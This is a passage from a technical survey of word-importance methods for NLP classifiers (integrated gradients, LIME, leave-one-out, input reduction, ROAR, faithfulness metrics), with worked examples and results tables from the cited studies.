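Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over a path instead of taking it only at the input. The path starts at a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text they use a zero embedding for every word. The path then runs in a straight line to the actual input, so at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, every embedding is $\alpha$ times its full value. The integrated gradients score of word $i$ is

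$$\mathrm{IG}_i = e_i \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f(\alpha e)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and takes the average. With five points, the "great" and "superb" example gives:

| Fraction of the path | Logit | Probability | Slope of the probability for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.310 | 0.642 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.721 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.419 |
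| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.943 | 0.162 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.053 |

The average slope is 0.399, so the two scores add up to 0.799. With infinitely many points, each score would be 0.431 and the sum would be 0.863, exactly the difference between the probability with both words and the probability with neither. This property, called completeness, holds because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. Comparing the sum with that difference therefore shows whether enough points were used. With five points the sum is about 7% too low, and with 20 it is less than 2% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. For a 20-word sentence, using that many points can take more computation than deleting each word in turn.

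Integrated gradients can assign nonzero scores to redundant words. If the logit is $-2 + 6 \cdot \min(a + b, 1)$, either word alone has the full effect. With both words present, gradient × input and leave-one-out both give zero. But along the integration path, the slope is 6 until both embeddings reach half their full value and 0 after that, so each word gets a score of 3.

Integrated gradients can still give a score of zero to a word whose deletion would change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Along the path from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so it gets the whole score of 1 and $x_2$ gets zero, even though setting either one to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so it allows this result.

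The baseline is another weak point, since nobody could write a sentence of zero embeddings. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. They tested the method on a classifier that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Many scores matched familiar rules, such as "how many" calling for a number, but the classifier also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. This looks like a dataset artifact, and the method exposed it without anyone having to suspect the name in advance.

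### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes words but doesn't use gradients. LIME makes many copies of a text, deletes a random set of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear function that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation includes only a limited number of words, to keep it short, and uses their coefficients as importance scores.

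In the example with the logit $-2 + 3a + 3b$, only four copies are possible. If all four have equal weight, each word's coefficient for the probability is 0.431, the same as its integrated gradients score. Putting almost all the weight on the full text and the two copies with one deletion brings the coefficient close to the leave-one-out score of 0.251. LIME scores therefore depend on how the copies are weighted, which is not part of the classifier.

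If the classifier is far from linear even for similar texts, no linear function will fit well, but one can measure and report the error on the copies. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the copies may not differ enough from the original to leave a flat region.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. In one of their examples, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The held-out messages apparently had the same artifact, so the accuracy score did not reveal it.

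### When disagreement is an error

Ancona and colleagues show that zeroing a feature also amounts to averaging a gradient, this time along a path where only that feature changes. The three scores for the probability in the running example therefore differ only in where they take the slope:

| Score | Where it takes the slope | Score of each word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | At the full text | 0.053 |
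| Word leave-one-out | Averaged while one word shrinks to zero | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | Averaged while all words shrink together | 0.431 |

Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of deleting a word, for the chosen form of deletion. When gradient × input is used to estimate that effect, any difference from the leave-one-out value is an approximation error, which anyone can measure by deleting the word. If the goal is instead to divide the effect of the whole text among its words, 0.431 is a reasonable answer, and its difference from 0.251 is not an error. Gradient magnitude identifies the words where a small change would matter most, so there is no reason to expect it to match either number.

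Agreement between gradient × input and leave-one-out does not rule out redundancy, since both give redundant words a score of zero.

Ancona and colleagues prove that all these methods give the same scores if the model is linear. The scores were also nearly the same for a shallow network trained on IMDB, which apparently treated each word as independent of its context. The methods differed on a network that recognized handwritten digits. Removing the pixels that single deletions ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Single deletions were better for finding a few important features, and integrated gradients for finding a larger group that mattered together.

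### Agreement in recurrent networks

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used gradient × input to choose the least important word to remove from a text. They report that it selected the same words as testing every deletion, but they give no figures. Agreement on the lowest-ranked word is also weak evidence of agreement on the rest of the ranking.

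Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, compared the two scores for a Bi-LSTM trained on movie-review sentences. In sentences of about 20 words, gradient × input highlighted 5.3 words on average and leave-one-out highlighted 5.8. They also wrote 66 positive examples with phrases such as "terribly impressive". When words were ranked from most negative to most positive, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 by gradient × input and 1.7 by leave-one-out. Leave-one-out measures real changes in the output, so the mistake probably lies in the classifier, which seems to treat "terribly" as negative even when it only means "very".

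A broader comparison comes from Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly wanted to know whether attention weights explain predictions, so they compared these weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. They used a Bi-LSTM with an attention layer and, for some comparisons, a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. The ranges below cover the average τ for different predicted classes:

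| Dataset | Attention and gradient, Bi-LSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

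Jain and Wallace report the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores only as a difference from the agreement between attention and leave-one-out. It is higher by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Attention and leave-one-out have an average τ of about 0.3 across all their datasets, so the τ between gradient and leave-one-out is roughly 0.5. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) describes gradient and leave-one-out scores as correlating well, but a τ of 0.5 means that they rank one pair of words in four in opposite orders.

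Not all of this is approximation error. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, but deleting a word changes those weights. They also used absolute values, so the comparison does not test whether the signs agree. In addition, τ weights every pair of words equally, and in a long review most pairs are two words that barely affect the prediction, so their order is largely noise.

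### BERT and other transformers

*Order in the Court* (2021) compared several explanation methods, including LIME, on 500 test examples per dataset. The average τ between methods, excluding attention-based explanations, was 0.43 for a Bi-LSTM and only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A τ of 0.11 means two methods put only about 55% of word pairs in the same order. The follow-up *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also found that almost none of the methods correlated strongly with each other on DistilBERT. Low agreement does not show which method, if any, is right.

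In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) instead tested each method separately. They used three datasets in which people had marked the important words: film reviews, tweets, and e-SNLI, which adds these marks to SNLI. For each dataset, they trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks for short word patterns.

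They measured five properties, including agreement with the human marks, how well the scores predicted the model's confidence, and faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they masked the 10% of words with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and summarized the model's performance in one number. A lower number means that performance fell faster. The results for BERT were:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets | Agreement with people, e-SNLI |
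|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 0.30 |
| Zeroing one word | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 0.47 |
| Gradient magnitude | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 0.62 |

Atanasova and colleagues' conclusion that gradient-based explanations are the best holds for BERT only with the unsigned versions, and even those did no better than random scores on the film reviews. The signed version, the one that estimates the effect of deleting a word, was about as bad as random scores or worse on all three datasets.

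They suggest that averaging over an embedding's many dimensions smooths out the differences. But the average is the dot product divided by a constant, so averaging cannot change the order of the words. More likely, positive and negative terms cancel out in the sum. The unsigned version prevents this by squaring each term before adding.

The poor result for zeroing one word is harder to interpret, because those scores are by definition the exact effects of zeroing single words. The test replaces many words at once, with a mask token instead of zeros. It therefore favors methods that find groups of words whose joint removal hurts the model, and a method can rank low and still be right about single deletions.

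Zeroing each word took about 12 times as much computation as gradient × input on e-SNLI and about 120 times as much on the film reviews, which average 835 tokens.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reports a different ranking for transformer text classifiers. Two methods based on Shapley values did consistently well on every dataset and measure, followed by the gradient methods. The measures test how well one can preserve or reverse a prediction by masking parts of the input. Shapley values are also computed by averaging over partly masked inputs, which may have given these two methods an advantage.

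### Larger language models

In transformers, gradients can also vanish inside the attention mechanism. A softmax turns attention scores into weights $s_j$ that add up to 1, so when one token loses weight, the others gain it. If $g_j$ is the rate at which the output changes with the weight $s_j$, the slope with respect to the token's attention score is

$$s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k \Big)$$

Suppose two tokens carry the same information, each with a weight of 0.49 and a $g$ of 5, and a third token has a weight of 0.02 and a $g$ of 0. Together the first two contribute 4.9 to the output, but the slope for each is only 0.49 × (5 − 4.9) = 0.049. Deleting one of them moves most of its weight to the other, so the contribution falls only to 4.8. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this effect "attention self-repair" and proves that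 it makes the slope small even when $g_j$ is large.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a remedy by Edin and colleagues. They divide the attention scores by 2 before the softmax, in the backward pass only, to make the weights more even. In the example, this raises the slope from 0.049 to 0.104. The change helps find the tokens the model used, but it could make predictions of a single deletion's effect less accurate, because the small slope accurately reflected a small effect.

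*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that integrated gradients can also underrate tokens in language models when most of the path runs through flat regions. It proposes adding the effects of masking tokens and second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the measured effects of altering individual tokens in two current models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten randomly chosen responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper's suggested explanation is that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise has more influence. Jain and Wallace raised the same problem about τ.

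If so, gradients may be good enough to pick candidates even when the full ranking is unreliable. For a 1,000-token prompt, one could compute gradient × input once and then delete only the 20 tokens with the largest scores, which takes 21 forward passes and one backward pass instead of 1,001 forward passes. The deletions would correct errors in those 20 tokens' scores, but would not reveal an important token that saturation had kept off the list.

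## Why deleting words can mislead, and the proposed remedies

A word's leave-one-out score is informative only if the classifier handles the shortened text sensibly, but ordinary training doesn't include sentences with words deleted. Because such inputs are out of distribution, the classifier's output may depend more on chance details of training than on what the missing word contributed.

### Reducing a text to one word

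Feng and colleagues studied this problem with a procedure they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, rescoring the remaining words each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. The words left at the end should be the ones the model needs, and one would expect people to find them important too.

They shortened only the hypothesis in SNLI and only the question in SQuAD (questions about paragraphs of text) and VQA (questions about images). A beam search, which follows several sequences of removals at once, helped them find very short versions. On average, 1.5 words remained in SNLI and 2.3 in each of the other two.

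One SNLI premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis was "Two man is dancing on the street". The model predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.98. When the hypothesis was cut to "dancing", the model still predicted contradiction, with a probability of 0.71, although the premise mentions dancing. On SQuAD, when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model gave the same correct answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

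To test whether the reduced texts made sense to people, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. Workers also chose whether they preferred each reduced text or one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text | Preferred reduced to random |
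|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

The model got all the reduced texts right, by construction. People did much worse, and on SQuAD and SNLI they showed little or no preference for the reduced texts over random ones. The SNLI results are less clear-cut than the others because people's accuracy on neutral pairs barely fell. Workers may have tended to label a meaningless hypothesis as neutral or contradictory, which would have been right for two of the three classes.

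One SQuAD paragraph describes where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practiced. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word deleted was "Broncos", which made the question unanswerable, but the model's answer was still Stanford University, with about the same confidence. The answer stayed the same as more words were deleted, even when only "did practice Super?" remained.

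As Feng and colleagues point out, a low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" is accurate here and reveals a defect in the model, which did not need the word. But if the defect appeared only after several other words had been removed, deleting one word at a time from the full question would not reveal it.

### Overconfidence and shifting scores

Feng and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a high probability for the correct answer and includes no inputs on which the model should be unsure, so the model never learns to lower its confidence on nonsense. Overfitting late in training does not seem to be the cause, because versions of the SQuAD model saved earlier gave similar results.

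The second explanation is that importance scores can shift sharply even when the prediction barely changes. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important. A saliency map for the full text may therefore be wrong for a slightly shorter version.

Dataset artifacts probably also contribute. Feng and colleagues gave 50 reduced SNLI inputs per label to a second model with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time. If the first model's predictions on these inputs were due only to quirks in its weights, agreement should have been closer to one third. More likely, both models had learned similar associations between single words and labels from SNLI.

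As a remedy, they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, measures uncertainty and is highest when all answers are equally likely. The fine-tuning maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

where the first sum covers the ordinary training examples, the second covers their reduced versions $\tilde{x}$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

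Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed about the same, and the reduced texts became longer:

| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Human accuracy before | Human accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 2.27 | 4.97 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 2.20 (all SNLI) | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.6% | 63.9% |
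| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The hypothesis about dancing shrank to "two man dancing", and the model still predicted contradiction with a probability of 0.72. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect. But the improvement on SNLI was small, and human accuracy on neutral pairs fell slightly.

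### Measuring support from similar training examples

Wallace and colleagues left the trained model unchanged but replaced its confidence with a measure called conformity. They computed it using deep k-nearest neighbors, a method by Papernot and McDaniel that stores each network layer's vectors for every training example. For a new text, the method finds the training examples with the most similar vectors at each layer. Conformity is the share of these neighbors that belong to the predicted class.

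The word score is then the drop in conformity after deleting the word. Wallace and colleagues used 75 neighbors at each of the Bi-LSTM's five layers, or 375 in all. If 360 of the neighbors of "a great film" are positive but only 240 of the neighbors of "a film" are, "great" gets a score of 0.96 − 0.64 = 0.32. Ideally, a strange text will have neighbors from several classes, and so low conformity, even if the softmax gives one class a high probability.

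Classifying by neighbors was about as accurate on SNLI as using the softmax (81.0% against 81.2%). Wallace and colleagues also tried rescaling the softmax probabilities so that confidence matched accuracy, but this did not improve the word scores. Rescaling lowers confidence for both full and shortened texts.

Conformity leave-one-out highlighted an average of 3.65 words per movie-review sentence, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for gradients. In phrases such as "terribly impressive", it gave "terribly" an average rank of 7.9, where rank 1 is the most negative word. The other two methods gave it average ranks between 1 and 2.

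Conformity agrees better with how people read "terribly", and Wallace and colleagues conclude that it gives more precise explanations. But conformity scores explain decisions made by a vote among neighbors, so they explain little about a classifier that decides by softmax.

They also checked how high known SNLI artifacts ranked among the words of the input when the label was the one associated with the artifact. A rank of 1 means that the word was always the most important:

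| Label | Word | Conformity leave-one-out | Ordinary leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | cat | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Neutral | sad | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| Entailment | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Entailment | outdoors | 2.93 | 3.26 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 tested words higher than ordinary leave-one-out did, and both methods ranked "nobody" first. Conformity is therefore useful for drawing attention to artifacts, but these rankings do not prove that it is more faithful. The words are known artifacts of the data, but we don't know how much this model relied on "no" or "cat". The result for "nobody" is the most convincing, since both decision rules depend on it.

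Conformity is worse than softmax probability at identifying important words in redundant text, because it changes only when the set of neighbors changes. If a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting one of them leaves the text with much the same neighbors, and sometimes no word gets a high score. The softmax probability usually changes at least a little, so ordinary leave-one-out can pick up some of these words.

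### Five ways to remove a word

The way a word is removed can also affect how strange the resulting text looks. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five replacement functions: deleting the word, setting its embedding to zero, blocking attention to it, replacing it with the mask token that BERT's pretraining uses for hidden words, and averaging the classifier's predictions over several versions in which a language model fills the gap with likely words.

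They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers (RoBERTa is a version of BERT with improved pretraining) on each of SNLI and SST-2, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Every function removed the same share of tokens, so they took lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less like the model's training data. The mask marker and blocked attention gave the highest accuracy. For RoBERTa on SNLI, the better of the two was up to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the third-best function. For BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask marker.

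Filling the gaps often scored more than ten points below the best function, but the comparison was not quite fair. Filling was so slow that Hase and colleagues tested it with one random set of removals per text, while the other functions used a majority vote over ten. Filled-in words can also change a sentence's meaning, which would lower accuracy even if the sentence looked normal.

Similar choices arise with large language models. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to tokens instead of deleting them. *ICE* (2026) finds that the measured faithfulness of an explanation depends on how tokens are removed. It tries replacing the removed tokens with others from the same distribution as the data, but warns that the replacements may preserve some of the information the test is supposed to remove. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore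 recommends comparing explanation methods only when tokens are removed in the same way.

### What the random seed has to do with it

Even if leave-one-out reports the model's output correctly, strange inputs can make its scores misleading. The usual explanation comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), who argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if accuracy falls after a removal, one cannot tell whether the model lost useful information or performs poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

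Hase and colleagues do not think this is enough. For a particular trained model, they say, it is clear that replacing a word changed the output. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but for strange inputs the score also depends on factors such as the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

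They imagine fine-tuning BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then scoring each word by replacing it with the mask marker. The marker alone never appears in the fine-tuning data, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. Suppose two models both give "great" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the bare marker 0.3 and the other 0.7. "Great" then scores 0.65 in the first model and 0.25 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

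This is a good argument, but Hase and colleagues do not measure how much word scores vary between seeds. There is some indirect evidence. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, masked the words of "The beautiful images and solemn words" one by one, starting with the most important. After three words were masked, the probability of a positive label had fallen from 99% to 72%. It then rose to 95% when only "words" was left. They also found that the vectors for masked texts moved further from those for the original data as more words were masked.

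*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether deletion scores from an open language model can explain a closed one. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.451 for deleting sentences but 0.168 for deleting single words. Chance differences in training could explain some of the low agreement on words, though two models may also rely on different words for good reasons. Either way, word scores from one model are a poor guide to another.

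### Training on shortened texts

Hase and colleagues propose training on shortened texts as well as full ones, which they call counterfactual training. Each example appears twice in its batch, once in full and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, both times with its original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacement functions almost disappeared.

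Feng and colleagues trained their models to be unsure about reduced texts, whereas these models learn to make the best guess they can from the remaining words. Hase and colleagues expect a well-trained model to give its best guess a low probability when those words are weak evidence.

However, this training may strengthen dataset artifacts. Training a model to label a fragment of an SNLI pair, such as "nobody", encourages it to associate that fragment with contradiction. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI test data would not reveal this, since the test data contain the same artifacts. A test set like HANS could show whether counterfactual training also affects reliance on lexical overlap.

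### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To judge whether an explanation has found the right words, researchers often use two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let $S$ be the set of words that the explanation selects, $x_S$ the text with only those words, and $x \setminus S$ the text without them. For the predicted label $\hat{y}$,

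$$\mathrm{sufficiency} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x_S)$$

$$\mathrm{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat{y} \mid x) - f(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus S)$$

Lower sufficiency values are better because they mean the selected words are enough to keep the model confident. Higher comprehensiveness values are better because they mean the model loses confidence without those words.

For the classifier where either "great" or "superb" is enough, selecting only "great" gives a sufficiency of 0, which is very good, but a comprehensiveness of 0, which is poor, because "superb" is still in the text. Selecting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.863. An explanation can therefore score better on comprehensiveness by including redundant words, which leave-one-out misses.

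Hase and colleagues averaged both measures over explanations of different lengths. They compared LIME and integrated gradients with random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best value of the measure. All three had a budget of about 1,000 passes through the model. Here are the results for BERT on SNLI and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, in percentage points:

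| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 2.2 | −1.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 20.8 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
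| BoolQ, random search | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |

Random search did better than integrated gradients in all 20 comparisons across five datasets and both kinds of training. It also did better than LIME in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency, but LIME did better in seven of ten on comprehensiveness.

Random search's wins are weaker evidence against the other two methods than they seem, because only random search optimizes the metric used to compare them. Hase and colleagues designed a search that swaps one word at a time and keeps the swaps that improve the score, and it outperformed random search. On short SST-2 sentences, it came within 0.01 points of the best possible result.

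Counterfactual training made it much harder to find explanations that scored well on these measures. With ordinary training, random search found parts of SNLI pairs that made the model slightly more confident than the full text did (a sufficiency of −1.5). After counterfactual training, the best parts it found made the model 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. Some of the high-scoring explanations for the ordinary models were probably fragments like Feng and colleagues' "dancing", which triggered a confident prediction without containing the evidence for it.

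*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploits the measures. It adds a component that detects the kind of input, so that the model can treat shortened texts differently. On a dataset about medical evidence, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention-based explanations and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random ones, without changing classification performance.

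The values are also hard to compare between models. Crothers and colleagues masked words in order of importance until the prediction changed. BERT and RoBERTa classified Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless about equally well, but masking never changed the prediction for 9% of comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. This does not make RoBERTa's explanations worse, because about 91% of the comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should not normally make it toxic.

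*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes newer "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that zero out only part of each word's embedding instead of removing whole words. If a word has a score of 0.8, each number in its embedding is kept with a probability of 0.8 for sufficiency and 0.2 for comprehensiveness. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model usually hasn't seen such embeddings in training either.

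The choice of measure can change a method's ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its own method came second or third when words were deleted in order of importance, but did slightly worse when they were added back in that order. It suggests this happened because the method gives many words similar scores, so a little noise can change their order. The method did better on the paper's soft measures.

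### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test that takes more computation. It scores the features of every training and test example, removes the highest-scoring features (say, the top 10%) from each, and trains and tests a new model on what is left. If the scores are good, the new model should be less accurate than one trained after removing random features. Because the new model was trained on inputs with features removed, the strangeness of such inputs is no longer a likely reason for a drop in accuracy.

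They showed that retraining is necessary with an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A network that was 76.7% accurate on intact images fell to 0.5% when a fixed color replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the original drop was due to the unfamiliar inputs. After retraining, removing the pixels that gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels, although both methods had looked effective without retraining.

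Redundancy is a problem for ROAR too. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is removed first and "movie" second, the retrained model can still recognize a positive review from "liked". The explanation then looks unfaithful even if the original model did depend on "great".

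Recursive ROAR computes new scores with each retrained model before removing more words. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a good scoring method should select that word next. On a dataset of long medical records, gradient scores appeared faithful only when tested with recursive ROAR.

They tested four kinds of scores with a Bi-LSTM and RoBERTa on eight datasets. The table below shows how much more damage each did than random masking, as a percentage of the largest possible difference. Negative values mean that masking random words did more damage:

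| Score | SNLI, Bi-LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | SST, Bi-LSTM | SST, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 18.7 | 50.7 | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| Gradient × input, unsigned | −10.7 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | −13.9 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| Attention | 36.5 | not tested | 15.7 | not tested |

On SNLI, integrated gradients was the best method with RoBERTa and the worst with the Bi-LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the scores need to be tested for each combination of task and model. Most methods were also better at finding the top 10% or 20% of words than at ranking the rest.

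ROAR trains a new model for each removal, so its results apply to a scoring method and an architecture on a dataset, not to the particular classifier one wanted to explain, let alone to a single prediction. It also takes a lot of computation, since testing one kind of score on one dataset with nine levels of masking and five random seeds requires 45 rounds of training.

The removals can also leak the label. Suppose "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews, so the test masks it there but leaves it in positive ones. The new model can then use "bad" as a sign of a positive review, which makes good importance scores look worse than they are. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a different problem with ROAR on images, a persistent "blurriness bias".

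### Models that expect missing words

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, returned to training a single model to handle missing words. They leave half of each batch intact and, for each text in the other half, mask a random share of the words between 0% and 100%. This covers a wider range than Hase and colleagues' four fixed levels.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets did not reduce its accuracy on intact texts, but it took up to about twice as long, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks. With every word masked, the models did about as well as always choosing the most frequent label, which is the best one can expect without any words, while ordinary models did worse.

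Madsen and colleagues also used a statistical test that compares the network's internal vectors for masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. Masked texts consistently passed as familiar inputs only with the new training. The test can miss a difference, so passing it is good evidence but not proof.

They then repeated the recursive test without retraining. They masked the most important words, computed new scores with the same model, masked more words, and so on. The table shows the average gap in performance between masking random words and masking the highest-scoring ones, in percentage points. bAbI-2 is a set of artificial stories with questions:

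| Score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Word leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Word leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out did far better here than zeroing single words did in Atanasova and colleagues' tests, probably partly because the model was trained to handle masks. The design of the new test may also have helped, since it recomputes the scores after each round of masking, which helps with redundant words, and removes words the same way leave-one-out does. Madsen and colleagues did not run the test on ordinary models because they consider the results meaningless there, so it is unclear how much the special training contributed.

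Unlike ROAR, this approach can test the explanation of a single prediction by the model actually in use. But it has to be built into fine-tuning, so it cannot test a classifier already trained in the ordinary way, and the specially trained model might rely on different words than an ordinary one. Like counterfactual training, it rewards the model for guessing correctly from fragments, so it could also make the model rely more on artifacts.

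*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a score as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a removal to within a set tolerance and the model was trained on that kind of removal. By this definition, leave-one-out scores for an ordinary classifier are not faithful even if they are exact. This seems too strict for someone who only wants to know what a deletion would do, but reasonable for someone who wants to know what the model learned.

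Most large language models generate text from left to right and are not pretrained with a mask marker. Madsen and colleagues suggest introducing one through additional training, or telling the model in the prompt that some text is redacted. The second option needs no new training, but it works only if the model treats a redacted word as missing information and not as a clue.

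## Influence functions and the effect of removing a training example

Leave-one-out retraining does to the training data what word leave-one-out does to the input. If $\hat\theta$ stands for the classifier's original parameters, $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after retraining without the example $z_i$, and $L_{\text{test}}$ for the loss on a test input, the score of the example is

$$L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta_{-i}) - L_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)$$

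A positive score means that the loss is higher without the example, so the example supports the prediction.

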